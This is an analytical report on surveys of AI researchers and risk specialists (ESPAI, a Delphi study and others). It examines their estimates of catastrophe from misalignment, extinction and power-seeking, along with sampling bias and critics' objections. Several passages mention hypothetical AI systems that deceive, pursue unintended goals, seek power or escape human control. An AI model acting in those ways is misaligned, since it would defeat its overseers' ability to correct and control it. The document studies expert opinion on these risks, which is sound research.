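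| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |

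Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic measures would lower the probability of misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a probability of about 17% without them.

The order of the first five means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the intervals for the probability of catastrophe overlap. False information has a higher average severity than misalignment, but the specialists considered misalignment more likely to cause a catastrophe. They must have been surer of moderate or severe harm from false information, and given more probability to both very mild outcomes and the worst ones for misalignment. A ranking by averages doesn't show this difference, just as a ranking by total concern may not show a large group of extremely worried people.

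The scale makes the effect stronger. Moving from 99 casualties to several hundred thousand deaths adds one point, and so does moving from there to human extinction. A risk that could kill everyone cannot score higher than one that could cost $100 billion. The average severity therefore leaves out most of what matters to someone who worries about misalignment mainly because it could cause extinction.

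### How much weight the probabilities can bear

The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes additional measures. Even with pragmatic measures, they gave all 24 at least 5%.

These probabilities seem too high for some of the milder risks. One of the 24 is exposure to offensive or harmful content, and its catastrophic level involves civil war or a general breakdown of trust. Five percent is a high probability for that within five years. The format may be part of the explanation, since people dividing 100 points among five boxes can easily leave a few in the last one to show uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues also point to research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters did. They describe their figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated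 frequencies.

The 24 figures also cannot be combined into one, because the risks are not independent and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. Treating the risks as independent, with a 5% chance each, would put that probability at 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, but a war fought with AI-designed weapons might count as a catastrophe under several headings.

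The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a habit of leaving points in the last box should affect all of them. But the comparisons are imperfect too, because different experts rated different risks. Thirty-four claimed knowledge of environmental harm, 84 of cyberattacks and weapons, and 125 of misalignment. Someone who has studied biological weapons for ten years probably considers them unusually dangerous, and that may be why she chose the subject.

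The effect of pragmatic measures is also hard to interpret. The specialists estimated that these measures would nearly halve the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment, which might mean they consider the problem quite manageable. But their estimates fell most for risks that started high and had more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say the study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

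### Concern and severity among the same specialists

At the end of the study, each specialist picked the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in those risks.

| Risk | Chose it among their top three |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
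| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received 12.5%. The most popular choice got about twice that, so the specialists had no dominant worry. ESPAI respondents could express extreme concern about every scenario, so most of them could easily agree that a given one matters. Limiting people to three choices shows how much their priorities differ.

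This question also offers a rare chance to compare specialists' concerns with their estimates of risk. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among their concerns but only twentieth in average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not capture. The specialists had just spent three rounds estimating likelihood and severity, yet they did not choose their concerns by those estimates alone. ESPAI respondents made no such estimates before rating the scenarios, so they had even less reason to base their ratings only on likelihood and severity.

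### Comparing the specialists with ESPAI respondents

The two studies sampled very different people. Experts in the Delphi study needed at least two years in a role related to AI risk or governance, or at least three substantial contributions to the subject. Many work on policy or risk management and do not build AI systems, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. ESPAI respondents qualified by publishing on any topic at a leading AI venue.

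Recruitment may have increased the difference. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Most of the other experts presumably came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't. About 79% of the experts were in North America or Europe. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, by contrast, 39% of the respondents who gave both dates for HLMI and a region of study had taken their first degree in Asia.

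The two surveys differ in their questions as well as their respondents. The Delphi specialists estimated harm over five years, while ESPAI respondents considered thirty, which leaves far more time for the systems in Russell's argument to appear. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm rank high in the Delphi study but are not among ESPAI's eleven scenarios, so there is no way to know how ESPAI respondents would have rated them. Similar labels may also cover different things. In the Delphi study, "false information" means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate campaigns count as disinformation, which fits most deepfakes better. The specialists also answered two years later, after systems had become much more capable. Where the results differ, these surveys can't show how much is due to the sample, the question or the date.

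Although the studies are very different, people who build AI systems and people who study their risks both rank three worries near the top: weapons and other dangerous tools, the manipulation of information, and the concentration of power or wealth. These worries seem not to depend much on which kind of work a person does.

Misalignment is outside the top five in both studies. Many ESPAI respondents may not know the arguments about it well, but that hardly explains the ranking from the Delphi panel, where 125 people claimed relevant knowledge. These specialists still took the risk very seriously, giving it roughly a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

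The study's risk categories probably also lowered misalignment's ranking. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons development or copying themselves, and its definition includes harm from misaligned systems. An expert who fears a deceptive system with goals of its own could have counted it under either heading. Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability of catastrophe among the top five risks, at 21.5%, and some of that presumably reflects fear of misalignment.

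## From the premises to catastrophe

Almost every ESPAI respondent answers two questions about overall risk, which concern the argument's conclusion. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 97% of respondents answered the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, and 95% answered one of the three questions about extinction.

### The wordings and the answers

The three extinction questions are all about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and differ only in the cause or period they name. The table quotes the wording that differs from the questionnaire and gives the results from Grace and colleagues. The last row shows the HLMI question for comparison.

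| Cause | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | – | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI, if it exists: "extremely bad" long-run impact | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |

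The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Suppose the 53% who answered below 10% under the broadest wording gave 2% on average. The other 47% would then have to average about 32% for the overall mean to be 16.2%. The median of 5% is the middle researcher's answer, and it doesn't show that a large group is far more worried.

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column sometimes as "at least" 10% and sometimes as "greater than" 10%. "At least" must be right, because the share under the control wording is 51%, and no more than half of respondents can have answered above 10% if the median was exactly 10%.

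The control wording produced the highest answers, although a consistent person cannot think extinction through loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, but with random groups this large, chance would rarely produce a three-point gap between the means. Naming a cause may make the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have estimated how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control. In either case, comparing the two wordings does not show how much of the perceived risk comes from misaligned systems and how much from misuse.

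The hundred-year limit lowers the mean by less than two points, so respondents seem to place most of the risk within the next century. AI Impacts also uses this wording to support its claim that the median researcher puts the total risk at 5% or more, since the total risk cannot be smaller than the risk over the next hundred years.

Grace and colleagues note that answers about HLMI are close to those about extinction, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians fit this reading better than the means. Largely the same people gave extremely bad outcomes of HLMI an average probability of 9%, and extinction or disempowerment averages of 14% to 19%. If extinction counts as extremely bad, the first figure should normally be at least as high as the second. Some respondents may expect weaker systems to cause extinction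 before HLMI exists, or may consider some forms of disempowerment only "on balance bad". The format of the HLMI question probably matters too, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and could raise one only by lowering others.

### When the premises moved and the estimates did not

If researchers based their estimates of catastrophe on the premises, those estimates should change as their views of the premises change. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers came to see the alignment problem as harder and more important, yet the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. They did become less hopeful about extremely good outcomes, for which the median fell from 20% to 10%.

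Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but answers to the two extinction questions asked in both hardly changed. Neither question has a deadline, so a researcher who thinks HLMI carries a 5% risk of extinction whenever it arrives has no reason to change her answer when she expects it sooner. A researcher should raise her answer only if she thinks an earlier arrival leaves too little time to make the systems safe.

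On the HLMI question, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The mean under the broadest extinction wording rose slightly, although a similar five-point fall would probably have been visible even with only 149 answers in 2022. The fall may therefore have more to do with the HLMI question than with a calmer view of AI. One possible cause is that AI Impacts made some changes to the order and flow of the questionnaire in 2023.

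Press accounts of the 2024 wave give a median of 10% and a mean of about 18% on the general extinction question. The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about two points. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more, so the median could reach 10% if three or four more in every hundred did the same. Because most people give round numbers, a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

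Comparing groups of respondents shows no clearer link between expecting HLMI soon and fearing it. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the others, and they gave extinction a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. But on the HLMI question, the Asian group's median for extremely bad outcomes was the same as everyone else's (5%), and its median for extremely good outcomes was 15%, compared with 10% in the North American group.

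### Optimists who see a serious risk

In 2023, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among respondents who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 52%, the neutral outcome 21%, and the two bad outcomes a combined 27%.

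Optimists made up 68% of respondents, and 48% of them saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw at least that chance. Among all respondents, 58% did. More than half of the people who take the possibility seriously by this standard are therefore optimists.

A researcher can consistently hold this combination of views, just as a patient may expect an operation to succeed and still want the surgeon to do everything possible about a 5% risk of dying. Headlines that most AI researchers are optimistic and headlines that most see a real chance of catastrophe can both be accurate, and many researchers are in both groups.

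### Why the shares cannot be multiplied

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the alignment problem as very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% rated it as harder than other problems. Multiplying the two shares gives 31%, but this is the share who accept both claims only if the two answers are statistically independent.

The published totals allow a much wider range, from 11% to 54% of respondents accepting both claims. If 54 of 100 respondents accept the first claim and 57 accept the second, at most 54 can accept both. The two groups add up to 111, which is 11 more than the number of respondents, so at least 11 people must be in both.

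If a fraction *a* of a group accepts one claim and a fraction *b* accepts another, the fraction accepting both is at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. In this example, the overlap is largest if everyone who thinks the problem very important also thinks it harder than other problems. It is smallest if nobody rejects both claims, in which case most people accept exactly one.

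The figures on optimism show how far off multiplication can be. Of the respondents, 68% were optimists and 58% gave disaster at least a 5% chance. From those totals alone, the share in both groups could be anywhere from 26% to 58%, and multiplying them gives 39%. The true share is 33%, because optimists were less likely than other respondents to give disaster at least a 5% chance (48% compared with about 78%).

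If a share *c* accepts a third claim, the share who reject at least one of the three is at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*). At least *a* + *b* + *c* − 2 of the group must therefore accept all three. The upper limit is still the smallest of the shares.

Power-seeking can serve as the third claim. At most half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that some systems would take actions to attain power by 2043. Based on the totals alone, the share of respondents who accept all three claims could therefore be anywhere from zero to 50%. The lower limit is zero because 0.54 + 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 is negative.

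The problem gets worse as the argument gets longer. With three claims, the lower limit is above zero only if average acceptance is above 67%. With five, as in the argument at the start of this report, average acceptance must be above 80%. Few ESPAI questions about the premises have that much agreement.

Weaker claims allow firmer conclusions. In 2023, 86% considered the alignment problem at least moderately important, 87% considered it at least as hard as other problems and 70% considered it at least as valuable to work on today. At least 43% must have held all three views, and at most 70%. (These limits are approximate because a few people skipped the question about difficulty.)

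Even if we knew exactly what share of researchers accept every premise, we would not know the probability of catastrophe. If the share were 31%, the probability might still be 2% or 90%, depending on whether those researchers were right and on how likely each of them thought the final step was.

### Which questions the same people answered

An analyst can replace these ranges with exact shares only where the same people answered the questions. AI Impacts says that the random draws at different stages of the questionnaire are not correlated, except those that set the format of questions about dates.

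About half the sample received all three questions about Russell's passage, and about half received the question about safety research. The two groups have 1,322 and 1,329 members, which add up to almost exactly the 2,650 people who finished the survey. Each respondent therefore seems to have received only one of the two topics. If so, no analysis of the 2023 data could show how many people both consider alignment very important and want more safety research.

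For questions at different stages, the expected overlap between the people asked each one follows from the size of each group. For example, about half of the 661 people who saw the control wording should also have read Russell's passage. The table estimates several overlaps this way and gives the margin of error for a share near 50%.

| Questions combined with those on Russell's passage | Estimated number who answered both | Margin of error |
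|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI | 1,300 | 3 points |
| Eleven scenarios | 670 | 4 points |
| Extinction through inability to control AI | 330 | 5 points |
| Taking actions to attain power by 2043 | 330 | 5 points |
| Whether the intelligence explosion argument is correct | 150 | 8 points |

The 2023 survey can show how pairs of views are related, but not how many researchers accept the whole argument, because too few people were asked about every step. Only about 80 respondents are likely to have answered questions on the alignment problem, the chance of power-seeking and the risk of extinction through loss of control. Adding the question on the intelligence explosion argument would leave roughly nine, if anyone received all four.

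Grace and colleagues have released the full set of questions along with the answers, so other researchers can study pairs of answers. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts announced open-source code by Tom Adamczewski, with the source data included, for anyone to run their own analyses. Adamczewski's report uses the code to analyze forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Comparing alignment ratings with extinction estimates would be simpler.

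The most useful comparison would be among the roughly 330 people who read both Russell's passage and the control wording. Given the limits above, between 36 and 180 of them rated the problem both very important and harder than other problems. If this group's extinction estimates were much higher than everyone else's, people's judgements of the danger would depend heavily on the two premises. If the estimates were nearly the same, researchers would seem to reach them in some other way.

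### Three places where agreement could fall away

A researcher can reject the argument's warning in three ways: by rejecting a premise, by accepting the premises but considering them irrelevant for now, or by accepting them all and still giving catastrophe a modest probability. Each position should produce a different pattern of survey answers.

The published totals leave limited room for the explanation that researchers give low estimates of extinction risk because they reject the alignment problem. If rejecting a premise keeps estimates low, people who accept it should give much higher ones, and answers to the control wording would tend to split into one group near zero and another far above it. In 2023, only 14% of respondents considered the alignment problem unreal or unimportant, while 49% put the probability of extinction through loss of control below 10%. Even if everyone in the first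 group was also in the second, about 35% of respondents must consider the problem at least moderately important and still give a probability below 10%.

Doubts about power-seeking could explain many more of the low estimates. At least half of the respondents thought power-seeking unlikely, enough to account for all 49% who gave low estimates. The totals don't show whether the same people did both. If they did, respondents who thought power-seeking likely should have given clearly higher answers to the control wording.

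A researcher who accepts the argument but considers it irrelevant for now would answer differently. She might expect HLMI in 2100, call alignment a very important problem and rate work on it today as less valuable than other work. If asked about extinction without a deadline, she could give as high a probability as anyone. At least 16% of respondents called the problem important but present work on it less valuable. If they did so because they expect HLMI to be far off, they should also have given late dates for HLMI but typical estimates of the long-run danger.

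The extinction questions alone don't reveal this pattern well, because their only time limit is a hundred years. A researcher who expects trouble in 2090 can ignore it today and still count it fully in her answer. A question with a twenty-year limit would distinguish her much more clearly from a colleague who thinks the danger is close.

Finally, a researcher can take every step of the argument seriously and still think catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose she gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving this century, the first designs a 50% chance of having goals nobody intended, and developers a 30% chance of then failing to correct them in time. If they fail, she gives such a system a 40% chance of gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. Her estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 5%, which is the median answer in the survey. She could sensibly call the problem very important and very hard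 while expecting people to avoid catastrophe.

If many researchers think like this, even those who rate the alignment problem highly should mostly give modest probabilities of catastrophe, and the totals show that they do. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that only one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more. Since 54% rated the alignment problem very important or higher, at least 44% of respondents must have combined that rating with a probability below 25%. That is at least four in five of those who gave the rating.

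Sampling error could change these figures by a few points, but not enough to affect the conclusion. It is harder to say how many of these people accept the whole argument. Some may agree with Russell that goals are difficult to specify but reject a later step, such as the claim about power. They would give the same answers about importance and overall risk as a researcher who accepts every step but thinks people will probably cope.

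### What other surveys found about the end of the argument

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael and colleagues, reports a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of respondents considered it "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems could lead, before the century ends, to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The other 64% disagreed.

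These figures are hard to convert into probabilities because "plausible" has no fixed meaning. A researcher who gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance might call it plausible because she would not board a plane with those odds, or might disagree because she does not expect it to happen. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 41% gave extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years at least a 10% chance. If language-processing researchers held similar views, most of them would be using "plausible" to mean a little more than 10%. But the two surveys asked about different events. A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war could leave many survivors, so the language-processing statement is easier to agree with in that respect. It is also narrower, because its wording about decisions made by AI seems to exclude a person who uses AI to design a virus.

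Researchers could also agree with the statement without accepting any of the premises. An automated warning system might misclassify a flock of birds as missiles and recommend a counterattack, which could cause a catastrophe without HLMI, an intelligence explosion or power-seeking AI. The researcher who accepts every premise and arrives at a 5% chance of catastrophe could well be among the 64% who disagreed. The 36% figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers accept the argument. It may not represent the whole field accurately either, because only about 5% of the target population took part.

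The other surveys that Grace and colleagues review mostly found a similar mix of hope and concern. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance and extremely good ones a 20% chance. In the Generation Lab's 2023 survey of computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. This is close to the ESPAI result, where 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But an optimistic professor may still see a 5% chance of disaster, and the published percentages don't show how many did.

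Karger and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. ESPAI's hundred-year question had a median of 5%. That question also includes permanent disempowerment and covers about two more decades, which should make its median somewhat higher but probably does not explain all of the difference from the superforecasters. The median among the 15 specialists in existential risk was 4.75%, though with so few people the true figure for such specialists could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Most of this group, who presumably knew the argument well, also thought humanity would probably survive.

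## How far the answers can be trusted

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not answer, and in 2024 about 90% did not. If interest in AI risk made people more likely to respond, the surveys overstate how widely the field accepts the premises. Critics also object that the questions steer people towards worry. The group eligible to answer changed between waves as well.

### Who answered and who did not

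A response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey of this size, though that doesn't make the respondents typical of their field. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but which suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The team wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and the 15% is the 2,778 people who responded as a share of the remaining 18,459.

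Paying respondents was probably the best safeguard against a skewed sample. In 2023 the team first offered $50 to 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. A researcher who never thinks about the future of AI may still take a 16-minute survey for $50, but would probably skip an unpaid one.

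The invitation to the 2023 survey did not mention risk, although it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, those 492 could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, which means that few of them can have left because of that topic.

The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

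Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard. The citation figures support her guess about seniority, but seniority seems to have little effect on the results. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The shortage of respondents from Asia probably lowers the overall risk estimates, because researchers educated there expected HLMI sooner and gave extinction a higher probability.

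The team's comparison still can't detect differences in opinion between people with similar backgrounds. It would treat two professors with the same country and citation count as identical, even if one enjoys speculating about the future and the other deletes any email about "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. Others decline on principle. In 2024, non-respondents could click a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who did so wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

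AI Impacts' main reply is that people with little previous interest in the subject also gave extinction a median probability of 5%. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce that median. It helps less with the premises, because the published breakdown by interest covers the questions about overall risk but not those about Russell's argument.

### How far a 54% result could move

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the alignment problem as very important or among the most important in the field. Respondents were 15% of those contacted. If the figure among non-respondents would have been 10 points lower, at 44%, the figure for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 54 + 0.85 × 44, or 45.5%, which is less than half.

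If a share *r* of people respond and the figure for non-respondents is *d* points lower, the survey overstates the true figure by (1 − *r*) × *d*. With *d* at 10 points, the error is 8.5 points at a response rate of 15% and 9 points at 10%. The lower rate in 2024 therefore adds little error by itself. The error depends much more on *d*, which nobody has measured.

The same formula gives the difference that would reduce each majority to exactly 50%.

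| Result in 2023 | Share of respondents | Difference needed to remove the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is at least a moderately important problem | 86% | 42 points |
| Some systems will find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82% | 38 points |
| Society should give safety research a higher priority | 70% | 24 points |
| Users in 2028 are unlikely to know a system's true reasons | 61% | 13 points |
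| Alignment is harder than other problems in AI | 57% | 8 points |
| Alignment is very important or among the most important problems | 54% | 5 points |
| The intelligence explosion argument has at least an even chance | 53% | 4 points |

Because the survey paid people and hid its focus on risk, a difference of 42 points is unlikely, but a difference of five points could easily occur. The last two results in the table therefore show that opinion is divided, but they don't establish that a majority of the field is on one side.

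Respondents' level of interest gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In 2023, 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave the alignment problem one of the two highest ratings, removing them would lower the share giving those ratings from 54% to (54 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3), or 49%. However, people with a milder interest could also be over-represented, and this calculation does not correct for that.

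Without any assumption about non-respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them consider the problem very important, to 93%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much any conclusion about the whole field depends on non-respondents being fairly similar to respondents.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and that the survey focuses on how much to worry instead of analysing risks carefully. If others who dislike the questions also decline, their opinions are missing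 from the results.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it. He complains that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Mitchell criticises the choice of venues, which leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others point out that some of the survey's funding came from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI.

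In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make the broader objection that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. The paper cites work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

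Of the questions about the premises, those about Russell's argument are the most open to the charge that they steer respondents. The passage has no counterargument, and three of the five answers about its importance are positive. Someone without a settled view may pick "moderately important" because it is the middle option. In 2023, 32% chose it. Even if half of them would have given a lower rating after a more balanced question, 70% of respondents would still have called the problem at least moderately important. The effect of the one-sided passage on the higher ratings is harder to judge. In Field's experiment, reading about AI risk for a few minutes barely changed people's answers, but ESPAI's team has not tested a version of Russell's passage with a counterargument.

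Dietterich's objection about HLMI applies to fewer questions. Respondents must assume that HLMI exists when they judge its long-run impact and the speed of progress afterwards, but not when they rate Russell's problem or estimate the chance of extinction. Respondents who never expect HLMI to exist can still answer the questions that assume it, but newspapers could misreport their answers as predictions that it will.

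The objection about special knowledge is also stronger for some items than for others. A machine learning researcher has probably trained a model that did something she did not intend, so she has relevant experience when she compares how hard alignment is with how hard other AI problems are. She learns nothing from her work about how governments would react to a dangerous system or whether humanity would survive one. Her answers about extinction therefore deserve less weight as forecasts than her answers about difficulty.

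### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace answered the critics in an October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts. She says half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and that the questions specifically about extinction came at the end. The survey was therefore not entirely about extinction, although the other half of the respondents read about it earlier.

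She gives two reasons for collecting guesses about an uncertain future. First, the answers disprove the once-common claim that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk. Second, governments have to act on some view of the future, even without a reliable model. When they speed up or regulate a technology, they are betting on its benefits and harms, and she would prefer them to hear from thousands of fairly well-informed people first.

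Grace's first reason is convincing even if the forecasts are worthless, because it concerns what researchers believe. Her second requires researchers' guesses to be better than other people's. She concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends responding with more dedicated study instead of acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich similarly says that respondents do not perform a careful risk analysis, and he wants funding for people who would.

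Critics have also suggested that respondents write "5%" when they mean something much smaller. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates saw examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who believed in a 0.0001% chance would write 0% or 1%, and that many ESPAI respondents gave figures well above 5%. She adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect.

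Her reply makes it unlikely that the median stands for a tiny number. But the experiment shows that people may not have a stable probability in mind before someone asks for it. The premise items ask for less precision, because respondents only have to choose between "unlikely" and "likely" for a system's behaviour. That leaves much less room for an error as large as a factor of a million.

Respondents may also think that nobody knows the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said that people know too little to estimate it. ESPAI respondents who shared this last view could skip the extinction question, but hardly anyone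 skipped it. Some respondents with this view may have written 5% or 10% because they were asked for a number.

Grace says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money pays respondents, to reduce the bias that critics worry about. Donors could still influence the team's choice of topics without the team realizing it, but anyone can read the questions and judge them.

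### Asking researchers in a different way

O'Donovan's team has run its own survey. Critics of ESPAI most often quote the team's finding that only 3% of AI researchers consider existential risk their main worry. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024, it emailed a random selection of 99,516 of them and offered no payment.

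O'Donovan and colleagues put their survey's response rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people in the final analysis. About 5% of those invited completed the survey, compared with about 14% in ESPAI's 2023 wave. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report comparing respondents with non-respondents, and they assume some self-selection. Doubts about who answered therefore apply at least as strongly to their survey as to ESPAI.

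Respondents answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4% and alignment and control, a separate category, to 4.0%, so at most 7.4% named either.

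No single worry dominates, which O'Donovan and colleagues see as a correction to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. They conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

But an open question that allows only one answer produces low figures for every worry. In the ESPAI wave of December 2024, only a few months later, respondents rated several similar harms. The table compares those ratings, as Portfolio reports them, with the answers to the open question.

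| Worry | Substantial or extreme concern, ESPAI 2024 | Named as the main worry, O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 83% | 8.8% |
| Dangerous groups with powerful tools, or malicious use | 69–72% | 10.6% |
| Economic inequality | 69–72% | 3.8% |
| AI with the wrong goals, or existential risk and alignment | 43–46% | 3.4% and 4.0% |

The categories match only loosely, but the second survey's figures are about nine times lower for false information, eighteen times lower for inequality, and thirteen times lower for existential risk. The 3.4% for existential risk does not show that researchers fail to take it seriously, because the figure for inequality was only 3.8%, yet most researchers in the same survey worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

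The open question measures which worry comes to mind first, and the answers tend towards whatever was in the news that week. ESPAI's ratings measure which worries people recognise on a list, and the list may suggest worries they would not have thought of themselves. Both surveys support the finding that researchers are more worried about how people use AI than about AI with goals of its own.

Answers to the open question do not establish that researchers see AI as a normal technology. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the questionnaire did not define the term. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Many respondents therefore accept something like the first premise of the risk argument without naming its conclusion as their main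 worry.

The two surveys largely agree on the balance of risks and benefits. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% said the benefits of AI equal or outweigh the risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. ESPAI respondents also mostly expected good outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues mention another survey, by Bao and colleagues, of 2,352 AI scientists, where the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Although its questions did not include probabilities of extinction, this result fits ESPAI's picture of optimists who see a serious danger.

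### Which changes over time survive

The switch from two venues to six affects only comparisons that span the 2022 and 2023 waves. Grace and colleagues found that, in 2023, respondents from the original venues and those from the others differed by about three months in their expected dates for HLMI and by about six years in those for full automation of labour. Adding venues therefore cannot explain why the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The published comparison covers dates but not opinions about alignment, so small changes in those opinions between 2022 and 2023 are less certain.

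People also enter and leave the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues again contacted respondents to the 2016 wave. This design can distinguish people who changed their minds from newcomers with different views, but it covers only 2016 to 2019. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave the alignment problem one of the two highest ratings rose from 39% to 58%. If 70% of the people eligible in 2022 were newcomers and the others had not changed their minds, 66% of the newcomers would have to give those ratings to produce this rise. That is possible, and it would mean that opinion in the field changed because of turnover.

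Non-response affects a trend only if the difference between respondents and non-respondents changes. To produce the whole 19-point rise in the perceived importance of alignment, that difference would have had to grow by about 23 points in six years. The rise very probably happened, as did the similar increases in alignment's perceived difficulty and in support for safety research.

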